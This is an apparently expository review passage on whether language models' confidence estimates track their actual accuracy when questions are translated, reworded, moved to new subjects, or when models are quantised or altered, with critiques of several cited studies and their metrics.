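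Pooling also changes the ranking. The original analysis averaged the scores from five sets, which put Sonnet 4.6 first with 39 points and Haiku 4.5 second with 32. Averaging gives a set with two errors as much weight as one with thirteen.

Across the 20 models, results on this test didn't predict how well stated confidence worked in the atlas (rank correlation −0.07). Gemma 3 12B withdrew wrong answers 26 points more often than right ones, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.505, which is close to guessing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference in withdrawals was 0 points, but the AUROC was 0.765. Both the questions and the form of the self-assessment changed between the two tests, so the mismatch could come from either. To measure the effect of a change of subject, a tester has to keep the form of the self-assessment the same.

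### Changing the language

Translating a question usually lowers an AI system's accuracy even though the content stays the same, so it is useful to compare the fall in accuracy with any fall in confidence.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 25 models on matched versions of the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The models were unusual in that developers had tuned them to output a probability for each option so that other software could act on it. Even so, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points outside English, while confidence fell by 1.8. By the ratio used earlier, confidence moved about half as far as it should have. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

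This lag matters when an application accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. Du and colleagues found that a threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Moving the threshold solves only part of the problem, because confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil, with AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853.

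How far confidence lagged behind accuracy varied with the kind of task. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On judgements about harmful content, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. The match on reasoning questions is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a system could lower its confidence in response to the language of the question without assessing its own competence.

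Confidence expressed in words can also be less reliable in one language than in another. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English, compared with 18% in Mandarin.

A multilingual test can also change the language of the question, the answer and the request for confidence all at once. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) varied the three separately across six languages, testing ten open models on 2,880 questions with P(True) as the measure of confidence. Changing only the language of the request for confidence moved calibration error by up to 0.04. The answers were identical, so accuracy could not have changed; the models' confidence changed when it should have stayed the same. The effect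 is small compared with the models' average calibration errors of 0.27 to 0.37.

### Rewording the request and the answer

Rewording within one language is a milder change, but it can still alter which questions a model gets right. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) paraphrased questions for four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Average accuracy did not measurably change, but between 8% and 23% of the answers did. Some changes in confidence on individual questions may therefore have been justified, though a tester who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that confidence should have stayed the same.

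*Calibration Is Not Enough* handles this by comparing confidence only when the reworded instruction produces an answer equivalent to the original one. Between 64% and 88% of the reworded instructions did so, depending on the question set, and the steadiness score described earlier excludes the rest.

The study also varies the answers while keeping the prompt fixed. Each model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and another model sorts the answers by meaning. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might say "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney". Confidence should be the same for the first two answers and different for "Sydney". The stability score measures how well a method meets the first requirement:

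$$\text{stability}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_i$$

Here SD*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of confidence among answers to question *i* that share the most common meaning. The sensitivity score measures the second requirement:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D_i^{\text{between}}-D_i^{\text{within}}\bigr|$$

*D*ᵢ labelled "between" is the average difference in confidence between answers with the most common meaning and answers with the rarest. *D*ᵢ labelled "within" is the average difference in confidence among answers with the most common meaning. A method that gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence scores 0 on that question.

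A simulation shows how a method can be well calibrated and still ignore the answer. Each simulated question has its own chance of success *p*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each answer is right with that probability. The method reports *p* for every answer to the question. Among answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right, so the calibration error is essentially 0. The Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/6, or about 0.17. AUROC is 0.83, because right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. Despite these respectable scores, sensitivity is 0, and the method cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

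Researchers tested ten methods on eleven models, with 1,000 questions from each of four collections. Nearly all the methods had high stability, but sensitivity was low. Average sensitivity across the four collections ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 for stated confidence and from 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True). P(IK) scored 0, which isn't a fault in an assessment made before the model answers. A low score is a more serious problem for stated confidence, which is supposed to describe the answer the model has just given.

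The sensitivity score can be near 0 without indicating a problem, because two answers can differ in meaning and both be wrong, in which case both should get low confidence. The formula also ignores direction, so a method that gave "Sydney" higher confidence than "Canberra" could score well. The researchers found that sensitivity for P(True) was 0.116 higher when one answer was right and the other wrong, which suggests that the score partly reflects correctness. It is most useful alongside AUROC, which takes direction into account.

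### When is a task new to the model?

Few subjects are new to a model trained on much of the web. Even a freshly written chemistry question may be new only in its wording, because the model has probably read the relevant chemistry.

Questions about events after training ended require facts the model hasn't read. But a model can learn to predict failure on recent events, so its low confidence may reflect only the date in the question. Questions about invented material don't contain that cue. Six of the word-learning questions in Cacioli's battery were designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong while keeping every answer and betting that it was right. Guessing between two options would have given about three correct answers, so something in the questions led the models to the wrong answers. Six questions are too few to support a general claim, and even an invented puzzle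 can resemble a familiar type.

A model that has memorised the solution to a problem can be right and confident about that problem without being able to solve others like it. Its self-assessment would look accurate on the original problem but could fail when the details changed.

Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery*, tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large still judged tasks feasible after the tasks were altered. In each of four areas (science, technology, engineering and medicine), each model wrote 34 tasks that it considered fully feasible, and confirmed this in a second prompt. Kale then made three altered versions of each task, or 408 per model. The alterations replaced technical terms with related ones, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. Experts removed versions that had become harder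 or made no sense. The model then had to either solve each altered task or declare it infeasible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 46% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale concludes that the models were originally confident because they had memorised the problems. The study doesn't establish this, because it has no direct evidence that the original tasks were in the training data and doesn't report how often the models solved the altered ones. If they could still solve most of the altered tasks, the change in appearance had made them underconfident, but if they now failed on most of them, many of the reversals were correct.

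The design also makes reversals likely even if altering the tasks has no effect. Every task entered the study because the model had called it feasible, so noise in the judgement could only appear as a change to "infeasible". The altered tasks also went through a different prompt, which explicitly offered the option of declining. Kale could have measured both effects by running the unchanged tasks through that final prompt. If a model then rejected 40% of its own unchanged tasks, a 46% rejection rate for the altered ones would be very weak evidence that the alterations mattered.

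### Building a fairer test

New questions are the best defence against memorised answers, provided the tester recognises that the facts behind them may not be new to the model. Yeom and colleagues included 960 new questions on history, geography, culture and celebrities, which they generated with Claude Opus 4.7 and checked themselves. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to those exact questions, but it may well know the facts, since the questions came from another model trained on similar text. To test for memorisation specifically, a tester can pair a published problem with altered versions that need the same method, then check whether accuracy falls and whether confidence falls with it.

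Each alteration should change one thing. Kale applied the replacement, translation and number changes in successive steps, so it is unclear which of them caused the reversals. Translation is a poor choice when the change is meant to leave competence intact, as the Tamil results show. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions, and the models they tested scored higher on the versions translated by a language model in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on those versions and 94.1% on the human ones, so a tester who relied on a language model to translate would have missed most of the loss.

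After changing the questions, the tester should measure the model's accuracy on them before interpreting its confidence, and should use enough questions to produce a useful number of errors. Cacioli calculates that at least 35 errors are needed to establish that a model keeps practically all its wrong answers, and up to 139 if the model withdraws a few. A model that is right 95% of the time would need 700 questions to make 35 errors.

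The marking also needs checking in each new condition, because a marker that works in English may fail elsewhere. Yeom and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human reviewers on a sample of multiple-choice answers. The judge marked 66% of them correct and the reviewers 38%. By the judge's marks, the models were only 3.8 percentage points less accurate on Hindi questions than on English ones, but matching the chosen option to the answer key gave a gap of 19.8 points. A model that had correctly lowered its confidence by 20 points in Hindi would have looked badly underconfident by the judge's marks.

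## Whether trained confidence carries over to new subjects

Researchers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately by giving it many questions and a record of how often it answered each one correctly. Its stated confidence usually becomes more accurate on similar questions. Testing it on questions unlike those in training is more informative, because rules that worked in training may fail there.

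Training can improve a model's confidence estimates on new questions in several ways. Most untrained models are overconfident, so training may simply lower their confidence across the board, which reduces calibration error wherever they were overconfident but leaves AUROC unchanged. Training may also teach a model to recognise hard questions, or to use signs of difficulty that it learned in pretraining. This raises AUROC, but another system reading the same questions could do as well. The model's self-knowledge has improved only if it draws on its own state, such as how firmly it settles on an answer. This also raises AUROC, so a higher AUROC on new questions shows that training did more than lower average confidence, but not whether self-knowledge improved.

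### Arithmetic that gets harder and easier

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind called CalibratedMath. It has 21 types of arithmetic question, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. Lin and colleagues measured the percentage of questions in each sub-task that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, answered correctly, and trained it to state that percentage as its confidence after each answer. The training examples, about 10,000 in total, all involved addition or subtraction.

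They tested the trained model on two other sets. One consisted of multiplication, division and related operations, which GPT-3 found harder. The other had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", which it found much easier. One can work out its average accuracy on each set from the scores of a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence *c*. If average accuracy is *a*, that baseline's Brier score is

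$$a(1-a)+(a-c)^2$$

With the published scores, this gives an accuracy of about 26% on the training set, 18% on multiplication and division, and 57% on the questions with many answers.

The test is hard to pass by accident because one new set of questions is harder than the training questions and the other is easier. A model whose confidence stayed at the training average would be wrong about its accuracy on both sets. A model that became less confident on anything unfamiliar would do well on multiplication, the harder set, but poorly on the easier one.

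Lower scores in the table are better. The calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of answers. The constant baseline uses the confidence that scored best on the training set.

| Source of confidence | Many answers: Brier | Many answers: calibration error | Multiply/divide: Brier | Multiply/divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
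| One of five labels, trained | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of "true", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant baseline | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On the easier questions, stated percentages were clearly the best method. They did slightly better than a constant confidence of 57%, chosen with hindsight to match the model's accuracy, which would have scored 0.245. The model's confidence also rose. Its average confidence was at least 41%, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. If average confidence was near 26% on the training set, it rose by at least 15 of the 31 points needed to match accuracy.

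On multiplication and division, stated percentages did no better than the constant baseline. The five labels did better than the percentages on these questions but worse on the easier ones. The untrained answer probabilities had the lowest Brier score on multiplication and division, but no method was best on both sets of questions.

Lin and colleagues also swapped the sets, training on multiplication and division. The model's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.407 on the questions with many answers, compared with 0.395 for the constant baseline. The training examples included very few confidences above 50%, and the model seemed to output only percentages it had seen in training. Some of the error may therefore come from how the model used the percentage scale.

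It is unclear whether GPT-3 learned about itself or about arithmetic. Its training target was its average accuracy on a whole sub-task, so "10 × 10 = 100" would get the same low confidence as harder products of two-digit numbers. A model that learned this target perfectly would have one confidence level for each sub-task, which is a fine-grained version of the history-and-law rule.

Lin and colleagues argue against the simplest form of this explanation. They fitted a statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format, and its Brier scores, 0.297 and 0.177, were worse than those for stated percentages. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because a statistical model trained on addition and subtraction could not learn that multiplication is hard or that naming a number below 100 is easy. GPT-3 could have learned both from its pretraining text.

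GPT-3 was also almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as after the full training. Fifty examples can't teach much about so many sub-tasks, so Lin and colleagues suggest that the model already had the information and learned only to express it. That seems right, but the information could still have been about which questions are hard.

### From trivia to stories, sums and code

Kadavath and colleagues tested a larger change of subject with P(IK), the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and trained the model to predict the share that were right. Then they tested its predictions on other kinds of tasks.

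With the largest model, AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on supplying the last word of a story passage. The ranking of questions by confidence therefore carried over to some extent to every task, and very well to arithmetic, but the average level of confidence did not. P(IK) was low for nearly all the story passages, whether or not the model could complete them, and its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than always predicting 50%.

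Kadavath and colleagues then trained on trivia, arithmetic, code and stories together. On arithmetic, AUROC rose only from 0.928 to 0.987, but the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.042. The model trained on trivia alone had mostly given higher confidence to the sums it got right, but its overall level of confidence was wrong. The high AUROC is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because long sums are visibly harder than short ones. On the school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, broader training raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 but turned general underconfidence into overconfidence.

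P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training had used bare questions. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall of fame was added. On the mathematics problems, hints towards the solution raised P(IK), hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it. These sensible adjustments show that P(IK) depended on more than the topic, but anyone reading the prompt could have made most of them.

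To check whether P(IK) measured only general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models with different pretraining data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other did. The other model's averages were 48% and 41%. P(IK) was therefore partly specific to each model, but the difference was only about six points. Because the check used trivia questions like those in training, it doesn't establish that the model-specific part carried over to arithmetic or code.

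Later attempts to transfer trained confidence between such different tasks have not always worked. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on the internal activations that models produced before solving a problem. Calibration improved inconsistently when the predictors were trained on one area (factual recall, logic or mathematics) and tested on another.

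### How much the question alone reveals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a prediction about whether a model will answer correctly comes from the question. They gave factual questions to LLaMA-3-8B and recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network, just before it answered. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the hidden state whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC, a score for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, reflects information about both the question and the model.

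For the question part, they trained a second network on the same record of right and wrong answers, but replaced the hidden state with an embedding, a numerical summary of the question's meaning. The embedding came from sBERT, which has only 22.7 million parameters and so can hold few facts of its own. Seo and colleagues call the resulting score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They subtract it to get the part they credit to the model:

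$$\text{model part}\approx\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{hidden state})-\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{question embedding})$$

They describe three shortcuts that can make errors predictable from the question:

- **Incomplete answer labels.** One collection lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, so the probe can learn that questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong.
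- **Domain.** The probe can predict success from the subject alone, as in the history-and-law rule.
- **Question type.** Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. In one collection, LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of these correctly but only 40% of questions that asked for a number.

AQE was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six collections, well above chance. Seo and colleagues then tested on domains that had not appeared in training, which removes much of the domain shortcut.

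| Collection and test | Hidden state | Question only (AQE) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, familiar domains | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, new domains | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain, familiar domains | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

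ParaRel and Mintaka consist of questions with short factual answers (the Mintaka rows exclude yes-or-no and numerical questions), while Explain requires longer descriptions. On ParaRel, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.185 on new domains, and most of its earlier success could have been achieved from the question alone. A researcher who tested only on familiar domains would have greatly overestimated how well the probe worked.

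A much simpler measure carried over better to new domains. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this measure's AUROC was 0.692 on familiar domains and 0.731 on new ones, where it slightly exceeded the probe's. It may carry over because a single number for how strongly the model favours certain words can contain little information about the topic. On Explain, however, it stayed below the probe, at 0.623 on new domains.

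### What the subtraction assumes

AQE clearly detects shortcuts, but the remainder is harder to interpret because the subtraction is valid only if the question part and the model part can be added together. They can't be added on the AUROC scale, where two useless predictors, each scoring 0.5, would sum to a perfect score of 1. Their gains over chance might be added, but not when the two parts overlap.

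Suppose a model gets every history question right and every law question wrong, and its hidden state perfectly signals whether it knows each answer. A probe on the hidden state scores 1, but so does a predictor given only the topic, so the remainder is 0. The remainder measures only what the hidden state adds to what the question already predicts, and it can be far smaller than the model's self-knowledge.

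The subtraction can also overestimate the model's self-awareness. LLaMA-3-8B may detect that a question concerns an obscure mathematician when sBERT does not. Obscurity is a property of the question that any model with broad knowledge could use, but the subtraction counts its effect as LLaMA's self-awareness. A fairer comparison would use a predictor with as much world knowledge as LLaMA, such as one trained on the answer records of many models.

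Seo and colleagues conclude that the model part grows once the shortcuts are weaker, but their figures don't support this well. The model part doubled on ParaRel, hardly changed on Mintaka and fell by more than half on Explain. Even the rise on ParaRel may come from the scale. With familiar domains, the question alone gave a score of 0.826, which left a gap of only 0.174 before a perfect score, and the hidden state supplied 35% of that gap. With new domains, the gap was 0.424 and the hidden state supplied 30% of it, so its contribution did not grow as a share of the gap.

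### From mathematics to science and trivia

More recent training methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and receives rewards according to how they turn out. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning about a problem and again after answering. The reward for each statement was

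$$1-(p-t)^2$$

where *p* is the stated confidence and *t* is the target. Before reasoning, the target was the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded. After answering, it was 1 if that particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The scores below are for the confidence the models stated after answering. "Before" refers to a version trained only to use the required format.

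| Model and test | Accuracy after training | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
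| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Training corrected the smaller model's average confidence on GPQA, cutting its calibration error by more than three-quarters, but didn't change its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A corrected average can't explain the larger model's result on TriviaQA. Training on mathematics made its confidence much better at separating right trivia answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.597 to 0.857.

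SimpleQA is the hardest test because accuracy falls to about 5%. If nearly all the calibration error there is overconfidence, average confidence was about 35% in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Both models were far too confident, but their confidence did fall between mathematics and SimpleQA. It fell by roughly 43 points in the smaller model, where accuracy fell by 73, and by roughly 37 points in the larger one, where accuracy fell by 77. By the ratio used earlier, confidence moved about half as far as it should have.

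As one comparison, Finlay and colleagues trained the 30B model to state its confidence just once, before reasoning, and it learned only its average accuracy. On mathematics, its calibration error was 0.023, practically the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. On SimpleQA, its average confidence was still about 80%, close to its accuracy on mathematics.

CALIBER's advantage over other methods may also come partly from better identifying which questions are hard. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, rewarding the confidence stated before reasoning for matching a single answer and the later one for matching the average. Calibration on new subjects got worse, with the larger model's calibration error on GPQA rising from 0.025 to 0.143. AUROC fell only from 0.731 to 0.725, so matching each statement to the right target mainly made the level of confidence more accurate.

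The second statement also added fairly little to the first. On the new subjects, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points after right answers and lowered it by 3.6 after wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first statement may be based on cues about domain, format or difficulty. If so, much of the transfer would come from the model judging question difficulty better, though they have not tested this directly.

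Reinforcement learning that rewards both confidence and correct answers can interfere with the ability being assessed, a risk that Yang and colleagues also point out. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that two such methods left Qwen3-8B 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points less accurate on mathematics than training for correct answers alone. Ni, Bi and colleagues avoided this loss by leaving the model's training unchanged and teaching a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's hidden states. The network's advantage over the other methods grew when they moved from mathematics to factual questions. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information that carries over to new subjects, but the approach doesn't improve the model's own stated confidence.

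### Law, medicine and a different way of asking

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) changed both the subject and the form of the self-assessment. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question several times and measured consistency, the share of its answers that matched the most common one. They looked up how often answers with that level of consistency were right and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. The training questions covered general academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia.

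In a separate condition, the model learned to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The training target was the question with the more consistent answers. A third version learned both tasks. The table shows the quality of stated confidence on three new subjects.

| New subject | AUROC: untrained / ratings / both | Calibration error: untrained / ratings / both |
|---|---|---|
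| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.13 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 / 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.18 / 0.15 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.20 / 0.15 |

Training on ratings improved discrimination by 0.04 to 0.06 on all three new subjects, compared with an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects. In law, even the improved AUROC of 0.63 is not far above chance. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions.

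Training on confidence ratings did not improve the model's ability to pick the question it would get right. Training on comparisons did not improve its ratings either, with AUROC changing by −0.02. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines, since improving a single estimate of its chances should have helped with both tasks. The estimate may have improved without the model being able to express it in the other format, but the model's answers would still be a poor guide for a user who asked in that format.

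Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version of the model to state its raw consistency, without converting it into a rate of success. On new questions from the training subjects, calibration error was 0.27 higher on average than with the conversion, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, was practically the same. The model had learned to rank its answers by consistency, and the conversion only corrected the average level of its confidence.

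### Sure of the same wrong answer

Consistency at least reflects the particular model, since two models can differ in how often they repeat the same answer to a question. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and if it is trained to report its consistency as confidence, it will be most confident in the errors it always makes.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* set out to distinguish the two. Its ten models predicted their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with whole topics kept out of training. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was

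$$1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly.

After training, confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics kept out of training, suggesting that it transferred. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, however, confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On new types of arithmetic, which were more similar to those in training,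 confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Across the models, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the new academic and medical topics. Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other sets of questions. It began to track accuracy later, and this extended little beyond the training material. The difference hardly matters when a model's consistent answers are usually right, but it matters a great deal in a subject where the model has learned a common mistake. Adding training questions from other subjects may not help.

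These correlations don't show how much the models use their own internal state to estimate how consistent their answers are. Obscure questions probably produce scattered answers in most models, so a system could predict some of its consistency from the question alone. The correlations also don't rule out some use of model-specific knowledge about accuracy on distant topics. But they give a concrete reason why confidence can transfer well on average and still fail on the errors a user most needs to know about.

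### From delegating to stating confidence

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B on one form of self-assessment improved another. The training used the Delegate Game, in which a model decides whether to answer a question or pass it to someone else. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) had used the game because its design discourages a model from choosing by surface signs of difficulty. Llama was trained only on which questions to answer and which to delegate, but its reports of its own confidence improved too, although this training included no confidence ratings.

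This differs from Steyvers and colleagues' finding of no transfer between ratings and comparisons. The tasks may explain the difference, since delegating and stating confidence both involve judging one question, while a comparison involves two. The studies also used different models and scores. The Llama study scored confidence by how well it matched the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options, measured separately, so its main result is closer to a measure of consistency than of correctness. A model could score well and still be confident about its habitual mistakes.

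The study also found that, after training, the activations behind the model's confidence reports contained more information about how certain it was of its answer. To test whether this information affected the reports, the researchers looked for directions in the activations, meaning patterns across many internal values that strengthened or weakened with certainty. Altering the activations along these directions changed the model's stated confidence but left its accuracy largely the same.

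Altering the internal pattern changed the model's reported confidence but barely changed its competence. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern represents the model's own competence, because altering a pattern that meant "most models get questions like this wrong" would also change the reports. Testing whether confidence follows competence requires a model that gains or loses an ability while the questions stay the same.

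## Changing the system while the questions stay the same

If a tester changes the model but keeps every question and prompt the same, a fixed rule based only on the questions, such as "history 90%, law 30%", will produce the same self-assessments before and after the change. Changing the subject or language is a less clear test, because such a rule could track those changes.

An intervention can disturb the model's self-report as well as its answers, because the same model produces both. Damage that spreads a model's probabilities more evenly over its options will lower accuracy and confidence together, even if the model has no information about what it lost. To check for this, the tester can compare confidence on the questions the model has stopped getting right with confidence on those it still gets right. Confidence should fall on the first group and stay the same on the second. If it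 falls equally on both, the report doesn't identify what the model can no longer do.

### How interventions disturb the report

One common intervention is quantisation, which stores each of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. It usually lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can damage the model's self-assessment. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested a small model that reads images on 100 photographs of food, in clean and degraded versions. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%. But the share of replies with a usable stated confidence fell from 99% to 64%, because the model often named the dish without stating a confidence. The AUROC of its token probabilities also fell, from 0.95 to 0.80. A tester who compared stated confidence before and after quantisation would be comparing nearly all the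 replies with a selected two-thirds of them.

More extreme rounding can prevent a report altogether. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models with 2-bit weights often got stuck repeating their reasoning, sometimes before reaching an answer and sometimes after.

Another way to lower competence is to use a smaller model from the same family. At 4 bits, Ferdous's larger model was right 93.5% of the time, against 88.8% for the smaller one, and it always gave a usable confidence rating. The larger model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.80 for the smaller model's, but the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. However, a smaller model isn't just a weakened copy of the larger one, so how it reports confidence may differ for reasons unrelated to its ability.

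Researchers can also remove particular facts from a model, a process called unlearning. In an example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), models answered a question about a fictional author after different removal methods. Some repeated the fact they were supposed to have lost, one invented a different fact, and one expressed uncertainty. If a removal method trains a model to express uncertainty about a topic, the model's later low confidence is no evidence that it monitors its own memory.

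Cutting a model's reasoning short removes the working that the model would judge if it assessed itself after answering. If it assesses itself before answering, it may have no way of knowing that its reasoning will be cut, and telling it would add a cue to the prompt. The remaining option, further training, can add or remove abilities, but it can also teach the model a new habit of reporting on itself.

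### Confidence as precision falls

Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the accuracy and confidence of two small models at several levels of numerical precision. They gave the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in eight different orders. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, not a confidence level the model stated. For comparison, the researchers added random noise to the weights, matching the average size of the errors from 4-bit rounding.

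The table uses the earlier ratio of change in confidence to change in accuracy, with both changes measured from the 16-bit model. The last column gives the same ratio after averaging each option's probability over four orderings of the options.

| Model and weights | Accuracy | Confidence | Ratio, one order | Ratio, four orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | 49.4% | 67.6% | – | – |
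| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 35.1% | 68.3% | −0.05 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, noise | 38.6% | 60.9% | 0.62 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3-bit | 25.4% | 76.7% | −0.38 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | 67.4% | 91.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, noise | 50.0% | 81.9% | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3-bit | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.73 | 1.1 |

At 3 bits, both models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller model's confidence had risen by 9 points and the larger one's had fallen by 30. The larger model was still overconfident by 35 points, despite its ratio of 0.73. Rounding to 4 bits left the smaller model's confidence almost unchanged. Noise of the same size lowered its confidence by 7 points, even though the noise reduced accuracy less. Confidence therefore depended on the kind of damage as well as on how much ability was left. The exact ratios are uncertain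 because the noise figures come from a single random draw for each model, and a second draw for the smaller model gave an accuracy of 33.4% instead of 38.6%.

Averaging over four orders of the answer options brought the ratio much closer to 1 in most cases. The smaller model at 4 bits often chose the same letter regardless of which option it labelled. It could therefore be confident in a different option in each order, and averaging lowered its confidence. For this model the drop was too large, with confidence falling by 19 points and accuracy by 7. The models' behaviour across orders evidently contained information about their lost ability that their confidence in a single answer did not.

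Quantization affects other models differently. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that confidence usually fell slightly at 4 bits but sometimes fell more, as with LLaMA-2-7B, where it dropped 13% on a set of questions about toxic language.

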